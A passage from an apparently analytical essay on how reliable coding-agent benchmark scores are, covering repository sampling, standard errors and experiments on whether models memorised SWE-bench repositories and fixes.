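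Miller advises evaluators to publish the number of groups alongside the number of questions. For coding benchmarks, the effective number of repositories would be more informative, since a raw count of 12 doesn't show that Django dominates the sample.

The method works poorly where it is most needed, in suites dominated by one repository, because it measures each repository against an overall score that the dominant one largely determines. If a suite has only one repository, the differences from the average add up to exactly zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero, even though the suite gives no information about variation between repositories. Under the assumptions of the worked example, applying the formula to Verified would on average detect less than half of the variance that comes from the repositories. A clustered error for Verified is therefore better than the usual one but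 probably still too small.

### Comparing two agents

Readers often care less about the exact score than about which of two agents is better. The better agent is easier to identify because both attempt the same tasks. If SymPy's issues are hard for every agent, they lower both scores and have little effect on the gap. Miller recommends calculating the difference in scores on each task, then the standard error of those differences. In one of his examples, where the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third.

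In generalizability theory, the two problems are called absolute and relative error. Absolute error includes everything that shifts scores, while relative error includes only what changes the order of the agents, such as one agent being especially good at Django. Relative error still depends on the effective number of repositories, but what matters now is how much the gap between agents varies across repositories. Suppose this gap has a standard deviation of 5 points between repositories and 40 points between tasks. On Verified, the standard error of the overall gap would be 3.1 points, so a lead of less than about six points could easily be due to the choice of repositories and tasks.

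Data are needed to tell whether rankings are stable in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study from outside coding, analysed five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. The study also estimated a generalizability coefficient, which is at most 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between models. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.58 depending on which data were included, and every interval included zero. With so few models and benchmarks, the data could not show that any overall ranking would stay the same on different benchmarks.

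### More repositories do not correct a biased choice

Everything so far assumes that the repositories are a random draw from the software of interest. No benchmark designer has made such a draw, because no complete list of the world's software exists and the practical filters described earlier exclude much of it. These calculations therefore describe how the score might vary if the same selection process had picked other projects, but not how projects that pass the filters differ from those that don't.

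Suppose half of all software would pass a benchmark's filters, and an agent resolves 80% of tasks in that half but only 60% in the other. Its true average is 70%, but any suite that uses the filters will give a score of around 80%, however many repositories it has. With Verified's standard error of 5.4 points, the 95% interval runs from 69% to 91% and just includes the true average. With 100 equal repositories, the interval narrows to between 76% and 84% and excludes it.

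An evaluator can correct some kinds of imbalance by weighting tasks, for example by counting each web framework task for less if there are too many of them. But weighting can't make up for a type of software with no tasks at all. The preference for popular projects is likely to raise scores, because models have probably trained on those projects' code.

### One repository per domain

Application domains add another level to the model:

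result = μ + d + a + e

where d is the agent's extra skill, or lack of it, in the domain. In SWE-bench Verified, the only testing framework is pytest. If an agent does badly on its tasks, the cause could be testing frameworks in general (d) or pytest in particular (a). More pytest tasks would give a better estimate of d + a, but even a million of them could not separate the two. That requires at least one more testing framework, and in practice several.

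Under the earlier assumptions, the score for a domain with 11 repositories and ten tasks from each would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of 6.9 points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more could be clearly distinguished from sampling error. Measuring four domains this precisely would take 440 tasks, and measuring 20 would take 2,200.

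If the claim extends to kinds of software that the benchmark leaves out, the domains must also be treated as a random sample, and having few of them adds error just as having few repositories does for Verified. The suite of 500 tasks and 100 equal repositories, if split evenly between build tools, database engines, data libraries and testing frameworks, has a standard error of 2.0 points for other repositories in those four domains. If the agent's average also varies between domains with a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling only four domains adds 0.01/4 = 0.0025 to the variance. The standard error for software in a wider range of domains is then 5.4 points, the same as for Verified in the earlier example. Spreading the repositories over 20 domains would reduce it to 3.0. Four domains are therefore a small sample for a claim about general competence, even when each contains many projects,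 and this calculation doesn't account for whether these four are typical.

### Earlier attempts to sample software

Software engineering researchers faced this problem before benchmark designers did, since they too test ideas on a few projects and hope that the results hold for others. In *Diversity in Software Engineering Research* (2013), Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird warn that a larger sample is not necessarily more general. They imagine a researcher who picks 20 projects at random from a website about the data format JSON. All 20 turn out to be JSON parsers, so the study reveals little about other software.

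They also distinguish diversity, which requires roughly equal numbers of each type of project, from representativeness, which requires the same proportions as in the population. A suite usually cannot have both, as the earlier example of web software showed.

One measure of a sample is its coverage, the percentage of a population that is similar to at least one project in the sample. The researcher first has to choose the population and the characteristics that matter. By default, two projects are similar if they match on every categorical characteristic, such as main programming language, and differ by no more than a factor of about three on every numerical one, such as lines of code.

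Nagappan and colleagues applied this to 20,028 active open-source projects, using language, size, age, number of contributors and three measures of activity. They then looked up the projects that researchers had studied in two years of papers at two leading conferences, and found 207 of them in the population. These 207 covered 91% of the population by language and more than 98% by each of the other characteristics. But when projects had to be similar in all seven respects, they covered only 9.15%. A benchmark could have the same weakness if it included many languages, many domains and projects of all sizes, but few of their combinations. When projects were chosen to maximise coverage, 392 were enough to cover half the population and 5,030 were enough to cover all of it.

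The projects that added the most coverage were mostly small. Seven of the first nine were Ruby or Python projects with fewer than 2,000 lines of code, while about a quarter of the projects in the population were that small. The projects in SWE-bench are far larger on average.

The measure's seven characteristics did not include what the software does, although Nagappan and colleagues note that this would be easy to add if the data existed. The blog Shape of Code objected to their use of "representativeness", which to statisticians means that groups appear in the sample in the same proportions as in the population. High coverage does not guarantee those proportions, so it cannot justify treating a suite's average score as an estimate for all software. The measure also assumes that results for one project apply to others with similar measured characteristics.

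Evidence from the same field suggests caution about that assumption. In 2009, Zimmermann and four colleagues tested whether a statistical model trained on defects in one software project could predict where defects occur in another. Zimmermann's slides, *Cross-project defect prediction*, describe 622 such combinations of 12 systems, including web browsers, parts of Windows and the database engines SQL Server and Derby. Only 21 combinations, or 3.4%, succeeded. Models did not transfer reliably even between two web browsers. A model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective components in Internet Explorer, but one trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of those in Firefox. Across all the combinations, having the same domain was associated with higher accuracy but had no significant effect on precision (the share of warnings that were correct) or recall (the share of defective components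 found).

The 3.4% figure is weaker evidence of poor transfer than it seems. A model succeeded only if its precision, recall and accuracy all exceeded 75%, and only two of the six models that Zimmermann lists for prediction within a single project exceed 75% on both precision and recall. The 622 combinations also come from 12 systems, several of them in multiple versions, so they are far from independent. The models used a handful of statistics, such as how much code had recently changed, whereas a coding agent can read an unfamiliar project before editing it and may therefore transfer its skill much better. The experiment is still a reason to test transfer between projects instead of inferring it from a shared domain label.

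### Do domain labels predict behaviour?

Processor designers have a similar difficulty with the SPEC CPU suites, collections of real programs used to measure processor speed. *Analysis of Redundancy and Application Balance in the SPEC CPU2006 Benchmark Suite* (Phansalkar, Joshi and John, 2007) responded to complaints that the 2006 suite had three programs from artificial intelligence and four from fluid dynamics, but none from electronic design automation, the software that engineers use to design chips.

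They measured how the programs behaved on five machines, for example how often each one had to wait for data from memory. They then grouped programs with similar measurements, regardless of their domain labels. Two of the three artificial intelligence programs behaved alike, but the third was very different. The missing chip-design programs, which they took from an older suite, behaved much like a path-finding program and a compression program already in the new one, so leaving out chip design had lost little variety. The new suite also contained a lot of repetition. Six of the 12 programs that mainly use whole-number arithmetic could predict the full set's speed ratings for eight commercial computers with an average error of 3.8%.

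Panda, Song and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 2017 suite in *Wait of a Decade*. For each of its four parts, three well-chosen programs predicted the average result to within 7%, whereas random sets of three were off by 22% to 50%. Chip-design software was again missing, but other programs covered its behaviour. But no program in the suite matched the demands that tests with the database Cassandra put on the processor, mainly in how the processor fetched instructions.

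In the SPEC studies, one missing domain mattered and another did not, and only measurement could show which. For coding agents, the equivalent measurements would be the results of many agents on each task. If the agents that do well on database tasks are always the ones that do well on web tasks, a separate set of database tasks adds little to a ranking. Phansalkar and colleagues caution, however, that a subset chosen this way does not reproduce the mix of programs that people actually run. Six programs can therefore predict a suite's average without predicting performance on that mix.

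## Experiments on whether models remember the repositories

Most projects in coding-agent benchmarks are public, so researchers have looked for signs that models remember them. Some experiments ask a model for facts that its prompt doesn't contain, such as the name of the file with the bug. Others disguise a familiar repository and check whether the agent does worse.

Remembering a task is different from knowing a repository. A model that remembers the Django username task knows that the developers ended the pattern with `\Z`, which doesn't help with any other issue. Knowing which file holds Django's username checks would also help with new Django issues, as it does for human maintainers, but not with an unfamiliar project. A benchmark can use new tasks to keep models from benefiting from task memory, but they can still use what they know about the repository. Preventing that requires projects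 the models don't know, so adding popular projects from more domains doesn't help.

### Naming the buggy file from the issue alone

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the repository, and asked which file needed editing. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file the developers had edited. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time and the weakest model 60%.

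The researchers repeated the test on 200 other tasks from the original SWE-bench, on 217 more recent issues from the same projects, and on 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. In each set, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the issues mentioned a path or an import that revealed the answer, so the researchers also calculated accuracy without those issues.

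| Tasks | Range over ten models | Average | Average without issues that mention a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 63% | 57% |
| Recent issues, same projects | 43–59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular projects | 46–56% | 50% | 37% |

These figures come from the study's charts. Its text gives slightly different ranges, with 50–68% for recent issues and at most 53% for the other projects.

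Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised both specific tasks and the 12 SWE-bench repositories. The charts support the first conclusion much better than the second. Accuracy was 17 points lower on recent issues from the 12 repositories than on SWE-bench Verified, but it was no lower still on issues from other repositories. If the models had special knowledge of the 12 repositories, they should have scored higher on recent issues from those repositories than on issues from others.

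The models still appeared to have some knowledge of the repositories. Without any file path in the issue, they named the exact file for almost 40% of recent issues and a similar share of issues in the other projects. Some of these answers may be good guesses from the wording of the issue, but the models have probably learned NumPy's layout about as well as Django's. The extra 20 points on Verified come from something specific to the older issues, most likely memory of the tasks, though recent issues may also concern newer or more obscure files.

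Average accuracy was only 25% on 75 tasks from 11 C# repositories. Those projects may be less familiar to the models, but the programming language also changed, so the low accuracy could be due to either or both.

### Rewriting deleted functions

A second test in the same study measured memory of the code itself. The researchers took the file that needed fixing and deleted every function that the developers' fix had changed. They gave a model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions. They calculated the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also appeared in the developers' version.

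Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 35% on Verified, 29% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18% on recent issues from the same projects and 14% on other projects. Averaged over the eight models in this test, overlap fell about seven points from Verified to recent issues and about two more on other projects, so most of the difference was again between old and new tasks in the same repositories.

Overlap alone can be misleading, because a fix often changes only a few lines of a function. A model that had memorised the faulty version would also match most of the fixed one. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both versions. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were about three to six points closer to the fixed version. On recent issues, most models' answers were closer to the faulty version, even though the issue described the fault. A model would produce this pattern if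 it had trained on the repository only as it was before the fix.

In a third test, the models saw only the lines just before each edit and had to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. The researchers didn't run this test on newer tasks. Some fixes are only a line or two long, so an unknown share of the matches could be guesses.

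### Naming every file

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a similar experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the models had to name all the files that the developers had edited. The experiment compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects, and with 159 issues from two monthly releases of SWE-rebench, which adds new tasks over time. The BeetleBox issues came from five well-known Python projects, including Ansible and Apache Airflow. The models received the issue alone, and then the issue with a list of the repository's files.

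In each cell below, the first figure is for Claude 3.5 and the second is for Claude 3.7.

| Tasks | All files, issue only | All files, with file list | At least one file, issue only | At least one file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65%, 63% | 76%, 73% | 73%, 71% | 84%, 82% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12%, 12% | 21%, 18% | 43%, 45% | 69%, 60% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17%, 19% | 43%, 44% | 35%, 39% | 87%, 82% |
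| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12%, 8% | 28%, 22% | 34%, 30% | 74%, 70% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the models did more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. They conclude that the models had probably trained on Verified's tasks.

That column exaggerates the difference, because naming all the files is much easier when there is only one. More than 80% of Verified tasks require changes to a single file, according to earlier work cited in *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If a model has a 60% chance of naming any given file, independently of the others, it will name all the files in 60% of one-file tasks but only 22% of three-file tasks, even though its recall of individual files is the same in both cases. BeetleBox seems to have many multi-file tasks, since Claude 3.5 named at least one of the files in 43% of tasks but all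 of them in only 12%.

When naming one correct file was enough, the models did about 1.6 or 1.7 times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. This measure has the opposite bias, because a task with more files gives the model more chances to be right. In the example, the model would name at least one correct file in 94% of three-file tasks. The models' real advantage on Verified is therefore probably between the two ratios.

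With the file list, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file slightly more often in the January 2025 tasks than in Verified, so the January issues were not harder to understand. Without the list, its success rate fell by 52 points on the January tasks but only 11 on Verified, evidently because it had already memorized many of Verified's file paths.

But the model could have learned those paths from the repositories without training on the tasks. SWE-rebench includes many lesser-known projects, so a model that had learned Django's layout but not its issues would show the same pattern. On the better-known BeetleBox projects, Claude 3.5 lost 26 points and Claude 3.7 lost 15. To separate the two explanations, this study would have needed new issues from the same repositories, which Liang and colleagues had.

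Neither study measures how much memory raises a benchmark score. In the benchmark itself, an agent can search the repository, so a model that doesn't remember a file's location can usually find it with a few more commands.

### OpenAI's search for memorised fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) extended this kind of test to newer models, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each Verified task. GPT-5 had the task description, the developers' fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details, adapting its questions to the answers. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

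In one of those examples, the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the developers' fix from the task's ID alone, including the file and line numbers. It also kept `^` at the start of the pattern, as the developers did, although the issue recommended replacing it with `\A`. A model working from the issue would have had little reason to keep `^`.

Other examples could reflect knowledge of the repository rather than of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the function that a fix to astropy had changed, and quoted four lines of code and the comment above them. The fix that OpenAI shows only deletes those lines. They were already in astropy before the fix, so a model could have learned them without seeing it, although the model still had to know or guess which lines the issue was about.

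GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. While working on the task, the model recalled that Django had added this option in about version 4.1. It may have learned this from Django's release notes. For this task, information about a later version of the repository was as useful as remembering the fix.

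OpenAI found that all the models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks, but it didn't publish how many tasks. It also reported evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, again without figures. It stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Using the same method on SWE-bench Pro, which it recommended at the time, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

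Remembering part of a fix doesn't guarantee success. In *SaltBench* (2026), a study of methods for AI software work, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of 15 Verified tasks. On two tasks it failed to solve, it wrote lines from the developers' fix before it had read anything that could have shown them. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 recalled the right condition from a Django fix but put it before the code that looks for a username under an alternative name, so the patch would have rejected some valid logins.

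### Disguising a familiar repository

The more direct way to find out whether familiarity affects scores is to remove it and run the benchmark again. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a system called SchrodingerRepo that changes how a repository looks but not what the software does. It makes four kinds of change:

1. **Rewording the issue.** A language model rewrites the issue and another checks that no requirement has disappeared. An engineer then reviews the result.
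2. **Renaming.** The system replaces the project's own names for files, folders, classes and functions, but leaves Python's built-in names and outside libraries alone. It works word by word, so that if "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" changes in the same way wherever else it appears.
3. **Reordering.** The system shuffles functions and classes within a file, while keeping any order that the program needs in order to run.
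4. **Rewriting.** An AI agent rewrites the code near the bug in a different form that does the same thing and still contains the bug.

A translation layer between the agent and the repository does the renaming. When the agent opens a file under `storage_engine/object_models`, the system opens the corresponding file under `django/db/models` and translates the contents before the agent sees them. It also translates the agent's commands back to the original names, so the original tests can still score the final patch.

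The researchers ran the benchmark's tests on the reordered and rewritten versions before giving the task to an agent. They kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which confirmed that the software still worked and the bug was still there. Reviewers also checked 100 random tasks for each of the four changes. To save computing time, the system reordered and rewrote only code that the developers' fix had touched, so reordering and rewriting are weaker tests than they might have been. Each result below for a changed version averages three differently disguised versions of every task.

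| Model | Original | Reworded issue | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

Together, the changes reduced scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points on the full benchmark. Gemini's score fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers ran it on only 300 tasks, which they had chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage.

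Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue had no effect on two models and lowered the third's score by two points. If the models mainly recognised tasks by the exact wording of the issue, rewording should have lowered scores more. But a model could still remember a task after the issue is paraphrased, especially when the agent can see that the project is Django.

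The agents also took between 62% and 116% more actions on average when the repositories were disguised with all four changes. For the two models with a published breakdown, more than 80% of the extra actions were for finding and understanding code, and the rest were for editing and testing. In one Django task, an agent working in the original repository searched for a method named in the issue and quickly found the right file. In the disguised version, it listed folders, read tests and configuration files, and experimented with the code. It submitted the same patch both times, but took 217 actions in the disguised version and 37 in the original.

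### Memory or extra difficulty

Some of the drop after renaming could occur because the new names make the code harder to read. A programmer can roughly infer what the class does from the name `QuerySet` but not from `LedgerSuite`.

Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The disguise increased the number of actions it took by 8%, compared with 76% on Verified. If the disguise simply made every task harder, scores should have fallen here too.

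This control is useful but weak. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which random variation between runs could hide. The researchers tested only GPT-5.4-mini on these tasks, so DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 have no control.

It's also unclear whether the control removes memory of the repositories as well as memory of the tasks. The model can't have seen fixes written after its release, but it may have been trained on earlier versions of the same repositories. If the repositories were familiar and the disguise still had no effect, that would suggest the drop on Verified came mainly from task memory. If they were unfamiliar, the drop could have come from memory of either the tasks or the repositories. Chen and colleagues note that the disguise added more work in older and widely used projects,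 so the sample seems to include both familiar and unfamiliar repositories, but they don't report resolve rates for each group. A better experiment would use new issues from Django and the other Verified projects, as Liang and colleagues did, alongside equally difficult issues from obscure projects.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents answered 144 questions about three other projects: the package manager Conan, the web framework Reflex and the video tool Streamlink. The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7 points, and DeepSeek's from 73.0 to 72.4. These projects may also be very familiar to the models, and the test included no unfamiliar projects as a control.

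In RepoMirage, Li and colleagues made repositories harder to navigate without changing how the software behaved. They routed imports through chains of extra files, renamed the file with the bug and put near-copies beside it, and moved fixed values into separate data files. The average score of eight models on Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and agents opened nearly three times as many files. The researchers attribute the drop to weak reasoning about how files relate to each other. Lost familiarity could explain some of it, but the decoy files and extra imports would slow down anyone, so not every loss in a changed repository should be attributed to memory.

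*RepoMirage* also tested stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 70.6% to 54.4%. The SchrodingerRepo experiment used mostly small or inexpensive models. Its one larger model, GPT-5.1, started at only 44.6%. Li and colleagues measured 65% for the older GPT-5 with the same scaffold, so the 44.6% probably understates what GPT-5.1 can do. None of these experiments includes the models that now score above 90% on Verified.

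The effect on those models could be larger or smaller. Stronger models may remember more, since exact reproduction of code in Liang and colleagues' third test rose from 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Claude 4 Opus. But they may also be better at working out what unfamiliar code does. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest original score in the SchrodingerRepo experiment and lost the fewest points, though it took about 54 extra actions per task.

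*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a renaming experiment that separates memory from difficulty more directly. The researchers replace 5, 10 or all 19 of a library's main names, tell the agent the new ones, and check which names appear in the code the agent writes. Using an old name that the agent wasn't given is a sign of memory, while inventing a name in neither set is a different kind of mistake. Both count only as failures in a resolve rate.

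### How much of a score could be memory?

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how memory of a task affects scores by testing separately for memory of the repository and memory of the fix.

To test whether a model had trained on a repository, the researchers chose snippets that recur in the repository's code and contain a rare word that is hard to guess from the context. They gave the model the text before the word and counted how often it supplied the word. They then calculated how likely that many correct answers would be if the model had never seen the repository. The test worked almost perfectly for SWE-bench Verified's repositories on three open models whose training data are public. On the closed models tested, it indicated that every model had trained on all 12 repositories. Having seen only some of the repositories therefore can't explain why a model does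 better on some Verified tasks than on others.

One experiment tested whether a model had seen a fix without questioning the model. It checked whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended. If it was, a model trained on a recent copy of the repository would have seen it. By this test, the Claude 4 models had probably not seen the fixes for 174 of the 500 tasks.

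The ten best entries on the leaderboard in October 2025 scored 4 to 8 points lower on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark. But a larger share of the clean tasks are hard. In the clean set for the Claude 4 models, 14% of tasks would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% in the full benchmark. Weighting the results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty reduces the drop to between 1 and 5 points.

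The effect looks larger on the hardest tasks, those that would take one to four hours, where all ten entries lost at least a fifth of their original score. But only 21 or 25 of these tasks were clean, so solving one more changes the result by four or five percentage points. The relative drops were larger still on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, up to 56%, though that set has only 128 tasks.

The estimates for Verified could be too low, because a model might have learned a "clean" fix from an older copy of the code or from the discussion on GitHub. They could also be too high, because a fix that later disappeared from the code may have been in a part of the project that changes often and is harder to work on.

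Anthropic used a different method in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on Verified. A Claude model compared every submitted patch with the developers' fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory, looking for signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the models had produced a suspicious patch. At its main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of its 13.1-point lead on the full Verified set remained.

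This shows that memorised patches don't explain most of the improvement between those two models. It is weaker evidence about the level of either score, because memory could have raised both by similar amounts. The method would also miss a model that remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote the code differently, and it isn't designed to detect knowledge of the repository. Anthropic noted signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

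The benchmark's faulty tasks give another rough estimate of how much prior knowledge raises scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious problems in about 82 of them (59.4%). If those tasks were impossible without prior knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Mythos Preview must have solved at least 50 of the faulty tasks, which added 10 points to its score. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved added about six points. These figures are closer to upper limits than to best guesses, because OpenAI described some of the faulty tasks only as extremely difficult, and a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test expects.

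These estimates overlap, so adding them together would double-count some of the effect. They suggest that memory and familiarity account for roughly 5 to 10 points of a typical strong model's score on Verified, with 15 points possible for models that remember more. That could easily change the order of two leading models, but it is too little to explain models' rise from resolving a few per cent of tasks to resolving most of them.

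The range mainly covers the advantage researchers can remove by changing names or leaving out known fixes. A model that understands how Django's database layer works may still recognise it when `QuerySet` is renamed `LedgerSuite`, and it keeps that advantage on every "clean" Django task. None of these experiments puts a limit on how much this deeper familiarity contributes, because every Verified task comes from a repository the models already know.

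## Comparisons that change the repository or the task

Comparisons between benchmarks, unlike experiments on SWE-bench Verified alone, can show how scores change when similar tasks come from different projects, or when different tasks come from the same projects. A score that falls when only the repository changes suggests that familiarity or domain skill affects the result. If the score falls when only the type of task changes, a wide range of repositories can't make up for a narrow range of tasks. Most comparisons change several things at once, so it is hard to attribute a gap in scores to any one of them.

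### Recent issues from old and new projects

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* introduces SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, all based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the repositories are also in SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands scaffold resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from those eight, and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from the other 85. The researchers interpret this difference as support for the idea that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's projects.

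The gap of 4.1 points could easily be chance. If all tasks are independent, its standard error is

√(0.2296 × 0.7704 / 216 + 0.1889 × 0.8111 / 1,103) = 0.031

or 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 10.1 points. An agent that was equally good in both groups would show a gap at least this large about 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the researchers would have needed about 1,500 tasks in each group.

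Even this calculation is too optimistic, because tasks from the same repository are not independent. Matplotlib supplies 85 of the 216 tasks, Pylint 57, Sphinx 39 and xarray 29, which leaves six for the other four projects. The effective number of repositories is 3.6 in this group and about 24 in the other. If resolve rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the gap is about 6.4 points. Django, which supplies almost half of Verified, isn't in SWE-bench-Live.

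The repositories shared with SWE-bench are also larger, averaging 744 files, compared with 383 for the others. Larger projects were generally harder, and those with more than 500 files rarely had a resolve rate above 5%. The agent did better in Matplotlib, Pylint and Sphinx than their size would suggest, as each has more than 700 files. Either familiarity or smaller fixes would explain this, but the researchers don't report the size of the fixes in each group.

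They ran the same agent with the same settings on Verified, where it scored 43.2%. Its score was 20 points lower on newer issues from familiar repositories, and only another 4 points lower on issues from other repositories. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to name the file with the bug.

Several things could account for the 20 points. OpenAI describes Verified as "increasingly contaminated". Human reviewers also removed many of its unfair tasks, and its mix of projects is different. SWE-bench-Live requires larger fixes, averaging 103 lines in 3.3 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. The agent resolved 48% of SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file. It resolved fewer than 10% of those whose fix covered at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none that required changes to seven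 or more files. The age of the issue mattered much less, since the resolve rate changed little from quarter to quarter.

### Less popular projects and finished applications

*Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, by Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, draws tasks from a much wider range of Python projects. Its SWEE-Bench has 885 tasks from 366 packages, with a median of 365 GitHub stars, compared with about 16,000 for SWE-bench. Its SWA-Bench has 535 tasks from 44 finished applications.

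The abstract of the version published at a 2025 conference reports success rates up to 60% lower than on SWE-bench, while the earlier preprint reports up to 40% lower. Both figures are relative drops from low scores. The preprint's figure corresponds to GPT-4o's fall from 16.6% to 10.2%, or 6.4 percentage points. The table shows the preprint's results for three models with the AutoCodeRover scaffold, on 535 tasks from each benchmark.

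| Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench (less popular packages) | SWA-Bench (applications) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Only GPT-4o's drop on SWA-Bench is clearly larger than chance would produce, even assuming the tasks are independent. None of the three models did much worse on the less popular packages, although fixes there average 170 lines, compared with 41 in SWE-bench. But those packages are far smaller, averaging 77 files rather than 1,491, so an agent has less code to search. This could have offset the effect of larger fixes, or of the models being less familiar with the packages.

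The applications also require larger fixes than SWE-bench, averaging 104 lines. The published abstract also lists poorer issue descriptions as a difference. But in the preprint, the applications' issues are longer than SWE-bench's (an average of 240 words, against 181), though they don't reveal more of the solution. The issues for the less popular packages are shorter, at 125 words.

Vergopoulos and colleagues tested which of these differences mattered by correlating GPT-4o's success with the properties of each task. GPT-4o succeeded less often when the fix had more lines, and this correlation was the strongest, between −0.28 and −0.40 in the three benchmarks. It also did better when the issue named the files to change. The length of the issue and the age and popularity of the repository had no clear correlation with success in any benchmark. Training data probably includes more material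 from popular projects, so the result for popularity is some evidence against a large benefit from familiarity. But popular projects may also have harder issues, which would hide the benefit.

GPT-4o resolved 12.2% of application tasks from before its training cutoff and 7.2% of later ones, which could be a sign of contamination. This was the only significant result among six such tests, which covered three models and two benchmarks. Even without any contamination, six tests would have about a 15% chance of producing at least one result this strong.

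Both sets also leave out most of the projects the researchers considered, because their automatic setup program succeeded for only 22% of the candidate packages and 29% of the candidate applications. Of the five failed applications they examined, three could be tested only by running additional containers, which the program did not support. Agents' success rates may be quite different on the projects it couldn't install.

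Differences in tests also complicate comparisons between repositories, because some projects' tests accept incorrect patches more readily than others'. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to make benchmark tests stricter, succeeded for 80% of Verified's Sphinx tasks but only 28% of its scikit-learn tasks. An agent's higher score in one repository may therefore reflect weaker tests.

### Public and private code

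SWE-bench Pro is a stronger test of familiarity because it includes code that has never been public. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its tasks into a public set (731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories), a commercial set (276 tasks from 18 startup codebases) and a held-out set (858 unpublished tasks from other open-source repositories). The open-source repositories have "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. The designers hoped these licences would discourage AI companies from training on the repositories.

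The table compares the public and commercial sets because Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which the benchmark's creators run, does not include results for the held-out set. The held-out set uses similar projects to the public one, but developers can't tune their agents on them, so it would make the best comparison. The 2025 scores are from Deng and colleagues, and the newer public scores are from Scale Labs. The newer commercial scores are from a September 2026 copy of Scale's results by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

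| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 results* | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 points |
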